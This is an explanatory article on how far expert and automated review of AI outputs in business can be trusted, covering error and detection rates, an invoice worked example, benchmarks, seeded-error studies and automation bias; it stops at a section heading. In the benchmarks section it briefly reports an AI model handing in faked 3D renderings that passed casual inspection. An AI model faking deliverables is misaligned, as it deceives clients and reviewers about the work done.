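# When human expert review of AI outputs in business can be trusted, and how it differs from automated checking

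## What does it mean to verify an AI output in a business process?

Verifying an AI output, such as a report, a bookkeeping entry or a recommendation to pay a claim, means checking whether it is correct. A firm can do this through expert review or automated checks. In expert review, a qualified person examines the output, before or after the firm uses it, and accepts, corrects or rejects it. In an automated check, software tests the output without a person. The test may follow a fixed procedure, such as recomputing a total, or use a second AI model to judge the output.

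Firms that use AI for this kind of work usually tell their clients that an expert checks it. How much this should reassure a client depends on how often the expert notices mistakes. Review has its own error rate, which someone has to measure.

### What firms check

The simplest case is assigning accounting codes to a transaction. When a supplier's invoice arrives, someone has to decide which account it belongs to, which department pays and how to treat the tax. An AI system can read the invoice and fill in those fields. There is usually a right answer, in the sense that two competent bookkeepers using the firm's list of accounts would mostly agree on it.

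Verifying a drafted report or legal brief is less clear-cut, because it has no single correct version, makes many separate statements, and can go wrong by leaving something out. An error rate for drafts also needs to specify whether it counts statements or whole documents. If a report contains 40 factual statements and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 40 are right is $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$, so about a third of such reports contain at least one error. The same system then has an error rate of 1% per statement and 33% per report.

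Other AI outputs are decisions, such as whether an insurer pays a claim, or whether a bank closes an alert about a suspicious payment or passes it to an investigator. These are difficult to verify because it is hard to get ground truth, the known correct answer used to score outputs and reviewers. An insurer may learn that it wrongly denied a claim if the customer appeals, but a customer it wrongly paid will probably keep quiet. A money-laundering alert that the bank wrongly closed may never come up again. So the errors a firm hears about can be unrepresentative of the errors it makes.

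### Where the check sits

The strictest arrangement is "human in the loop", which in its exact sense means that a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. People also use the phrase loosely for any process that involves a human. The exact definition specifies who must approve an output and when, but not whether that person finds any errors, so a clerk who approves a thousand items without reading them still meets it.

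A cheaper arrangement is to have a person review only the outputs that software flags because they look doubtful, perhaps because the amount is large or the invoice doesn't match a purchase order. Everything else is accepted without human review, so the reviewer's skill matters only for errors in the flagged outputs.

A firm can also let all the outputs take effect and examine a sample afterwards. This is too late to stop most errors, but it mainly helps the firm estimate how many there are and notice when the number rises.

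### A worked example: 10,000 invoices

Suppose an AI system codes 10,000 invoices and gets 200 of them wrong. Its error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, is 2%. A reviewer now goes through all 10,000. The reviewer has a detection rate of 80%, which is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to be round.)

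| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct invoices | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The 40 wrong invoices in the "passed" column are escaped errors, meaning wrong outputs that pass every check and that the firm then uses. Review has cut the share of wrong invoices from 2% to 0.4%, assuming that somebody resolves each flag correctly. If the reviewer wrongly changes some of the 490 invoices that were already right, the share will be higher than 0.4%.

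The other thing to notice is the 650 flags, of which only 160, about a quarter, are real. This surprises people, because a 5% false-alarm rate sounds low. But the 5% applies to 9,800 correct invoices and the 80% to only 200 wrong ones. In general, with $N$ items, error rate $e$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$:

- escaped errors $= N e (1-d)$
- share of flags that are real $= \dfrac{e d}{e d + (1-e) f}$

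Better AI therefore makes a reviewer's flags less trustworthy. If the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and the reviewer performs as before, 50 invoices are wrong and only 10 of those escape review. But the reviewer still raises about 490 false alarms to catch the other 40, so only about one flag in 13 is real. A reviewer whose flags are usually wrong has good reason to start trusting the machine. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

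A real firm doesn't see the table. It sees only that reviewers checked 10,000 invoices and changed 160, which is an override rate (the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject) of 1.6%. That rate could mean there were 200 errors and reviewers found 80% of them, or that there were 1,600 errors and reviewers found 10%, leaving 1,440 wrong invoices in the accounts. The firm's review records look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the firm needs ground truth from outside the review, such as a batch of invoices whose correct codes it already knows.

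The cheaper arrangements catch fewer errors. Suppose software again flags 80% of the wrong invoices and 5% of the correct ones, and a person then examines only the 650 flagged invoices and recognises 80% of the wrong ones. The person catches 128 errors and 72 escape, 40 because the software never flagged them and 32 because the person passed them. In exchange, the person reads 650 invoices instead of 10,000. Whether that is a good trade depends on what an escaped error costs.

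With sampling, the firm might draw 500 of the finished invoices. About 10 of those would be wrong and the reviewer would find about 8, which suggests an error rate of 1.6% when the true rate is 2%. The estimate is too low because it leaves out the errors the reviewer misses. It is also noisy, since chance alone could put the number found anywhere from about 3 to 14.

### What makes an operation critical

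Whether forty errors that escape verification are trivial or disastrous depends on how much harm each one does, whether anyone can reverse it, and how late someone discovers it.

Cost is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the reviewer spends one minute on each of the 10,000 invoices and five more on each of the 650 flags. That takes about 221 hours, which at 40 dollars an hour costs roughly 8,800 dollars, or 55 dollars for each of the 160 errors caught. If a miscoded invoice costs the firm 25 dollars, the firm would be better off not reviewing every invoice. If it costs 5,000 dollars, the review saves far more than it costs, and the main concern becomes the 40 errors the reviewer missed, which cost 200,000 dollars in total.

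The harm an error does depends partly on whether it can be reversed. An accountant can undo a miscoded invoice with a correcting entry. Money sent to the wrong bank account is harder to get back. A law firm can withdraw a brief that contains a false statement, but the judge has already read it.

Delay makes matters worse because AI errors can repeat. If a system puts a supplier's bills in the wrong account, it may well do so every month, so an error that someone would have fixed in January becomes twelve errors by the year-end audit. Delay also limits where in the process a check can go. A firm can reasonably sample invoices after they are processed if it can still correct them before closing its books. But if a payment leaves the country within the hour, a check the following week is too late to stop it.

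How critical an output is depends on the operation it is used in, so the type of document is a poor guide. The same miscoding is harmless on a stationery bill but serious on a bill that changes a tax return.

### How good AI outputs are in late 2026

The error rate in the example was an assumption. Published tests give some idea of the error rates reviewers now face, though each test measures something fairly specific.

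*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), one of the more realistic benchmarks, uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. Professionals had already done most of them for pay, and the median project took a human 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

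The best agent scored 2.5% on this test in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same page lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. This is very fast progress, but a client would still turn down well over half of the best model's projects in the test.

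The jobs in that test are long, and one serious flaw fails the whole deliverable, so the result doesn't mean that office work has a 59% error rate. Coding an invoice, for example, takes a moment and leaves few ways to go wrong. The test also doesn't separate failures that anyone would spot from those a busy reviewer would miss. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes one of the second kind, a 3D-modelling project in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 handed in faked renderings that only someone who opened the model file and inspected the geometry could detect. Human evaluators didn't always agree on the scores either. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement a little over 94% of the time, and these evaluators had a professional's finished version to compare against, which a reviewer in a firm normally lacks.

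An AI's accuracy depends as much on the task as on the model. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on a test of operating a computer but 51.4% on one of business workflows, according to Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores lower than Fable on computer use (81.5%) and slightly higher on business workflows (53.9%). Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, asked models questions about long professional documents, with evidence spread over text, tables and footnotes. It reported in September that the leading model met all of the experts' criteria in only 33.2% of tasks. That figure is low partly because missing one criterion fails the whole task. A third of the 40-statement reports contained an error for the same reason, since one wrong statement was enough.

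For reviewers, though, the most useful figures may be those on guessing. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, on which a model may decline to answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong, partly right or not attempted). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

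These figures leave correct answers out of the denominator, so they are not error rates across all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies only to the other 42%, which works out to between 4 and 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting answered 79% correctly, with a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 67, according to Artificial Analysis, which implies about 12 wrong answers per hundred. Fable therefore gives far more correct answers than Gemini but also, by this measure, more than twice as many wrong ones.

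Which of the two models is easier to work with depends on how their answers are checked. When a model declines to answer, it in effect flags the item for a person to look up, without flagging any correct answers by mistake. A confident wrong answer looks just like a right one, so the reviewer has to find it among the rest. A firm that reviews only flagged items might reasonably prefer the model with fewer correct answers.

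Companies' own figures can differ widely from these. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% about three hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. On AA-Omniscience, the same model's rate was 50%. The gap between that rate and OpenAI's figures most likely comes from different questions and different denominators, and a buyer can learn very little from a figure labelled only "hallucination".

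A firm that wants to know how often an AI system makes errors on its work has to test the system on that work. The research organisation Epoch AI did this in November 2026, when it gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, which included the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

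## How many errors do expert reviewers find?

People who check an AI system's work need testing on that work too, and the usual way to test them is to plant mistakes in it. Someone who knows the correct answers changes some of them, then gives the material to reviewers without telling them how many changes there are. Each planted mistake is called a seeded error, and the share that the reviewers find estimates their detection rate. Reviewers must not know the number of errors, because if they know there are eight, they can keep looking until they find the eighth, which they couldn't do in ordinary work.

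### Why counting corrections doesn't work

The 160 corrections in the invoice example could have come from a few errors and a good reviewer, or from many errors and a poor one. Reviewing another 10,000 invoices would give the firm more corrections but still no way to separate the error rate from the detection rate.

Seeded errors can distinguish a thorough review of a pile with few errors from a poor review of a pile with many. Suppose the firm adds 50 miscoded invoices to the pile and removes them before anyone pays. If the reviewers find 40 of the 50, their detection rate is about 80%, and the 160 real errors they corrected suggest a total of $160/0.8 = 200$. If they find only 5, the rate is about 10% and the total is probably around 1,600.

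These estimates are rough with only 50 seeded errors. If reviewers find 40 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 67% to 89%, which puts the number of real errors between roughly 180 and 240. If they find 5, the interval is about 4% to 21%, which puts the number between roughly 750 and 3,700. The estimate is least precise when reviewers find few of the seeded errors, but the firm still learns that its reviewers miss most errors.

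All this assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. If the firm plants swapped digits while the AI system misreads contracts, the measured rate will be too high. To test AI reviewers, Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026), and notes that nobody knows how that mix compares with the errors in real papers. Litvak also did not measure false alarms. A detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who flagged every line would find every error.

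Some work also lacks an agreed answer. For example, lawyers sorting documents for a lawsuit often disagree about which ones are relevant. Whoever plants errors to test reviewers will therefore tend to choose ones that no expert would dispute, which are probably easier to spot than the average mistake.

### The record before AI

Researchers have used this method for decades to measure how well people check each other's work. The results are not about AI, but they give a baseline for how many errors a careful reader finds.

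Raymond Panko, of the University of Hawaii, has collected many of these studies. The detection rates below come from his 2016 review, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*.

| Task | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Proofreading for simple misspellings | 81% |
| Proofreading for harder misspellings | 66% |
| Inspecting a spreadsheet (nine experiments, over 1,000 people) | 60% on average |
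| Inspecting program code alone | 20% to 40% |

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 undergraduates a spreadsheet with eight seeded errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then checked the spreadsheet again in groups of three, and the groups found 83%. But no group found an error that all its members had missed when working alone, and one group left out an error that a member had found.

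These were students, but experienced spreadsheet developers also missed many errors in a 2004 study by Anderson that Panko describes. The developers looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty, and nobody found all of them. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest errors, half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%.

Errors also survive in spreadsheets that firms use. Panko brings together several studies, mostly by commercial auditing firms, in which inspectors spent days on each of 85 working spreadsheets. The inspectors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets, even though the people who built them had presumably looked them over at least once.

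The closest precedent for expert review of AI drafts may be the review of audit working papers, which contain the tests, calculations and evidence behind an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts. Junior staff prepare them, and more senior auditors read and approve them. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) summarises experiments in which reviewers rarely found more than 50% of deliberately planted errors even in highly simplified settings, and found less than 50% in somewhat more realistic ones.

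Audit researchers divide the errors into two kinds. Mechanical errors are wrong calculations or miscopied numbers, and finding them takes little judgment. Conceptual errors are misapplied procedures or misread results, and they can occur even when every number is right. For example, a preparer might discover during a test that unpaid bills are missing from the accounts, and treat this as a one-off when it calls for more testing.

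Auditors at different levels of seniority tend to find different kinds of errors. *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (Harding and Trotman, 1999) found that senior auditors were better than junior staff at identifying conceptual errors and worse at identifying mechanical ones. A senior paired with a junior outperformed two seniors or two juniors. *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) found the same pattern one level up, with managers catching more conceptual errors and seniors more mechanical ones.

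Bamber and Ramsay (2001), in *Workpaper Reviews*, tested whether each rank should look only for the errors it is good at finding. Among 35 managers and 39 seniors from one accounting firm, those who looked for one kind of error took longer, on average, and made more mistakes than those who looked for everything.

Reviewers are poor judges of their own performance. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that audit reviewers, both seniors and staff, were overconfident in their judgments about errors. Panko's students were also overconfident when they inspected alone. Panko suggests, plausibly, that this is because people remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many remain. A reviewer who has just found five errors feels thorough even if the document contained 60. The firm therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence in place of a measured detection rate.

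### Professionals checking AI output

The experiments on AI output are newer, and they don't all measure the same thing. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports one of the larger ones, a randomised experiment on school marking, registered in advance, with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The work deserved 8 in the "harsh" version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the "lenient" version, where only one was. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the other half that an algorithm had.

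No AI model did any grading, so the experiment tests the effect of a label. (The researchers did ask ChatGPT-4o to grade the exercises, and found that it made similar mistakes.) Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points off. One who counted the correct answers would be at zero. The averages, in points, were:

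| Proposed mark | "From a colleague" | "From an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5, should be 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5, should be 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Under both labels, between 46% and 64% of the original three-point error remained after a teacher had reviewed it, even though the list showed which answers were right. This result bears most directly on how well experts check.

The label made a smaller difference. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the algorithm label added 0.30 points to the distance in the harsh version (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), which they report as a 22% increase. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. They found no significant difference in the lenient version, but the interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version.

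The harsh effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or rated themselves highly on technology. It was small or absent among the others, although the differences between some of these groups are uncertain. The researchers suggest the effect arises because a harsh mark makes an algorithm look competent. That does not fit well with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both versions. The teachers also gave those ratings after marking the work, so the explanation is tentative.

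The average distance also doesn't measure how often teachers found errors. An average of 1.5 points could mean that half the teachers corrected the mark fully and half left it alone, or that everyone moved it halfway. Some teachers may also have had reasons to depart from the count of correct answers, since several commented that marks should allow for illness or learning difficulties. Teachers typically spent seven minutes on the whole survey, in return for a 50-cent donation to charity.

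Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, gave reviewers a much harder task. DiscoveryAgent is an AI system that carries out research projects. The team produced a paper from one of its runs, on predicting how mutations affect proteins, and then inserted statements that misrepresented the code or the logs. Four reviewers were given the paper, the code and an hour to find the errors. They reported 21 problems in total, one of which matched an inserted error.

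Four other reviewers also had an hour each, but they could question an AI "audit agent" that searched the complete record of the research. They reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched inserted errors. On average, each reviewer found 3.5 different inserted errors, compared with 0.25 in the first group.

Queen and colleagues describe this as a 14-fold improvement, but each group had only four people, and if the reviewers without the agent had found one more error between them, the improvement would have been sevenfold. The second group also had research records that the first group lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the agent contributed. The other 20 problems that the first group reported weren't necessarily false alarms, since an AI-written paper can contain mistakes that nobody planted. The striking result for expert review is that the first group found almost none of the planted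 errors, even with all the code and an hour to read it.

Experts can also fail by rejecting AI-supported work that is right. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) gave highly experienced auditors a client's discount rate, the figure that converts future income into a value today, and advice from a valuation specialist who correctly called the rate aggressive. The researchers kept the advice's conclusion the same but varied how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills, often digital ones, gave less weight to the AI-heavy advice, while those who had written about their strongest skills did not.

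The auditors who discounted the AI's advice did so because they were sceptical of it, and this made them more willing to accept the client's figure. An experiment that only plants errors in AI output can't detect this failure, and a reviewer who distrusted everything would score well in such an experiment.

### What raises and lowers the rate

The kind of error probably affects the detection rate most. In Anderson's study, the same developers reviewing the same spreadsheet found some errors more than five times as often as others. A single detection rate is therefore an average over the mix of errors the reviewer faced. Suppose a reviewer finds 60% of mechanical errors and 10% of conceptual ones. The overall rate is 55% if nine errors in ten are mechanical, but 35% if only half are. If an AI system stopped making arithmetic slips but kept misreading contracts, the reviewer's detection rate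 would fall even though the reviewer had not become any worse.

Omissions are particularly hard to find because a reviewer has to know independently that the missing item, such as a liability, should be there. Panko reports that reviewers tend to detect very few of them, and that they made up 31% of the errors people made in one spreadsheet experiment. When Litvak tested several AI systems as reviewers, the seven errors that none of them caught were all places where information was missing from the paper.

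Time per item limits how much a reviewer can look up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI drafts containing seeded errors. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one item and all of them when it could look up nine. People are less dependable. Panko's students had time to inspect the whole spreadsheet and still missed 37% of the errors. Extra time helps only up to a point, because a reviewer can look at a cell without seeing what is wrong with it.

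General experience does little to help reviewers find errors. Panko cites a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues in which people with more spreadsheet experience finished sooner but found no more errors. A firm that assigned its veterans to review might save time without improving accuracy.

Experience with the particular subject seems to help much more. Owhoso and colleagues found that auditors were effective only in the industry they specialised in. Gold and colleagues report that the specialists found 75% of the errors common in their industry, well above the usual 50%.

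Experience of doing similar work also helps reviewers find errors. In *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, Carrasco (2016) had some accounting students prepare basic audit tests before they reviewed similar ones, while others only reviewed. Those who had prepared tests found more mechanical errors. Carrasco was concerned that junior staff at audit firms can't learn from basic work that is sent to distant service centres. Giving that work to an AI system could also deprive them of practice, and the firm might not notice the effect until its current reviewers had retired.

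### When errors are rare

Errors were unusually common in the experiments so far. Panko's spreadsheet had eight, and every Greek teacher saw a wrong mark. But a reviewer of invoices may see an error in only one invoice in 50, or one in 200 if the AI improves.

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It is less clear whether the effect is as strong for someone reading a report, and none of the experiments with people described above varied how common the errors were.

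Part of the effect could come from reviewers deciding that checking isn't worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* told an AI reviewer that each lookup took 3 minutes and an escaped error would waste 10 hours. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if the chance of an error exceeded $27/600 = 4.5\%$. The model checked more when it was given a higher error rate, but almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and the switch came close to the break-even point. Well below that point, its detection rate would be near zero, although it could find every error when it looked. This was one AI model given explicit times, so the result is at most suggestive about people. But a human reviewer with a long queue and a reliable machine faces the same trade-off, usually without anyone having worked out the times involved.

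Suppose the AI's error rate on 10,000 invoices falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the reviewers, now seeing fewer errors, catch 50% of them instead of 80%. Before the AI improved, the reviewers missed 40 of 200 wrong invoices. Now they miss 25 of 50, though they would have missed only 10 if they had still caught 80%. The firm would end up with more undetected errors than before only if the detection rate fell below 20%.

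The firm's estimate of its errors is affected more. If the firm still assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors, it will see 25 corrections, infer about 31 errors and conclude that 6 escaped, when 25 did. A detection rate measured last year, on a less accurate system, can therefore make the current output look more accurate than it is.

### From experiments to daily work

Reviewers should find more errors in experiments than in everyday work, because in an experiment they usually know that the task is to find errors, and they have only one document and no client waiting. This is consistent with the drop in detection rates that Gold and colleagues describe between simplified audit experiments and more realistic ones.

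Other differences work the opposite way, making reviewers miss more errors in experiments than they would in practice. An auditor at work knows the client, can ask the preparer what a figure means and is accountable for the result. The participants in these experiments mostly reviewed unfamiliar files from invented companies, with nothing at stake. Carrasco found that students reviewed better when a high-ranking auditor was in the room, which suggests that people would catch some of the errors they miss in experiments if somebody important were watching.

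It is hard to say which set of differences is larger, so neither 60% nor 50% is a reliable estimate of a particular claims department's detection rate. The differences between kinds of error probably carry over better to other settings, since they appear among both students and experienced auditors. To measure its own rate, a firm can plant errors in the ordinary queue without announcing the day, so that reviewers are as hurried and trusting as usual.

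## Why do reviewers accept wrong AI outputs, and what reduces it?

Planting errors shows a firm how many mistakes its reviewers miss, but not why, and the remedy depends on the reason. One bookkeeper might accept the code the AI entered because it is already in the field, while another might suspect a mistake but accept the code to avoid filling in the correction form.

### Following the machine

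*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A bookkeeper makes an error of commission by approving a laptop that the AI has coded as stationery, and an error of omission by missing something the AI did not flag. Errors of omission can happen even when the bookkeeper reads every invoice, if they read the unflagged ones less carefully.

Even very experienced professionals follow wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, each shown with a suggested AI rating. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did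 almost as well when the suggestion was right (79.7%) but much worse when it was wrong (19.8%).

Those figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. One experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) included a group that worked without AI. Participants, who were not medical experts, classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. Those using the AI saw its recommendation above each picture. It was wrong for 10 of the 60 samples, the ones with 60% dark cells and 40% light. People working without the AI misclassified 4% of these samples, while people who saw its recommendation and had read no warning about it misclassified 35%.

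Most participants who saw the AI's recommendations said afterwards that they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 16.7%. So people can know roughly how often a system is wrong and still follow its wrong recommendations.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says people follow a machine's wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or trust its output more than their own judgment. It adds that the strength of this tendency seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. People also skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to keep in mind, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). If so, reviews will probably be least reliable when reviewers are busiest.

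It's less clear that AI is a special case. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, just as the wrong proposed mark swayed the Greek teachers under either label. Much of the problem may therefore come from seeing any answer before forming one's own.

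### Warning the reviewers

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments using the same kind of task. The table shows how often participants misclassified the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read beforehand | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% |
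| | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | A general warning that AI can err | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | The same general warning | 32% |
| | No warning | 35% |
| | The same warning, but no AI to help | 4% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that firms should emphasise the risk of error over the rate of accuracy. The support for this is weaker than it looks, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group told nothing, but only in the second half of the trials with AI. The general warning worked in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on.

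Warnings probably do some good, then, but a firm shouldn't count on them, because they don't identify which recommendations are wrong, and most participants could work out for themselves that some were. The warnings seem to have done little harm. In the first experiment, participants who read about the AI's errors did about as well as the others on the samples where its advice was right. However, the task was easy to do without help, so they had little to lose by ignoring the AI.

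### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers accept wrong outputs partly because they see the AI's answer first, a firm can delay showing it. The reviewer gets the same invoice or claim file as the AI and commits to a decision before seeing what the AI proposed. Researchers call methods that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a related idea, in which the system lists evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one.

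Cognitive forcing has worked better than warnings, but not consistently. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in experiments with one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which none of the three forcing methods reduced the AI's influence. The methods did worst with participants who scored low on enjoyment of effortful thinking ("need for cognition"), and those may be the people a firm would most want to help.

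Whether the reviewer or the AI gives an opinion first may also matter less for overall accuracy than for how often reviewers accept the AI's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. That average includes the cases in which the AI was right, but deciding first is meant to help when the AI is wrong.

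Reviewers take longer when they decide before seeing the AI's answer. If coding an invoice from scratch takes three minutes and checking the AI's code takes one, then deciding first on 10,000 invoices takes 500 hours instead of about 167. A person does all the work, and the firm uses the AI as a second opinion. This can make sense for a large insurance claim, where the decision comes down to a yes or no and a sum of money, but it makes little sense for stationery bills.

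Reviewers can't form their own answer before seeing the AI's when the output is a 40-page report, unless they write another report. They could instead list the main points the report should contain before opening the draft, which might help them notice omissions. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments above involved single decisions.

### When correcting the AI takes effort

Reviewers may also accept a wrong output because rejecting it makes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 non-experts recruited online. Each person saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves and modelled the errors on ones that real language models make. Half the participants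 also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

The results count only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Participants who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they accepted more of the wrong ones but rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

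So the extra step seems to have made people more reluctant to object, without making them worse overall at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Whether a firm should mind depends on which mistakes do more harm. In the invoice example, false alarms outnumbered real errors three to one, and a small obstacle to flagging might save more time than it loses. When an insurer is about to deny someone's claim, the same obstacle could deter a reviewer from objecting to a wrongful denial. Beck and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the outputs and another correct the ones the first group flags, so that flagging creates no extra work for the judges.

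The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that laziness explains most of the missed errors. Half the participants could win a bonus of 0.75 pounds if they were among the most accurate 10%, and this had no meaningful effect. People spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it rightly or wrongly. The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules about which figures count.

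One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A bonus won't help someone who lacks the knowledge to see the error. This bonus was also small, and most people could expect not to win it. Accountants would presumably know the rules better, so these rates are a poor guide to expert review. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the misses the suggestions caused.

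### Should firms choose sceptical reviewers?

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall than those who liked it.

A firm would not obviously benefit from giving review to its sceptics. The sceptics in the experiment also rejected more correct figures, and the experiment's unusually high share of wrong figures favoured people who do that. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%. In the invoice example, only 2% of the outputs are wrong, so each extra percentage point of false alarms creates as many mistakes as 49 extra points of detection remove. A sceptic who catches 10 points more of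 the errors and raises 5 points more false alarms would have come out ahead in the experiment. With the invoices, that reviewer would catch 20 more errors and wrongly flag 490 more correct outputs, which could still be worthwhile if a missed error is very expensive.

Scepticism may also be hard to create. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three wrong figures at the start and others three right ones, but found no clear effect on how they judged the rest. Some earlier experiments found that people relied less on an AI after seeing it fail early, so the question isn't settled. Training reviewers by showing them a few of the AI's mistakes might not make them more sceptical.

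### Making the check cheap

A firm can also reduce the effort of checking. Many AI systems explain their answers, but *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. In other cases, an explanation can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. For example, a page of fluent reasoning about why an invoice belongs in a certain account takes time to verify and makes the answer look well considered.

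Links to sources are more promising because they can let a reviewer check an output against its source rather than rely on judgment. *Enhancing Understanding* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. If an AI gives a contract's notice period as 60 days and links to the right clause, a reviewer can check it in seconds. A link to the first page of a 90-page contract saves much less time, and a hurried reviewer may take the link itself as proof that the answer is right. Links also don't help a reviewer notice a liability that the draft omits.

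### Showing how the AI did the work

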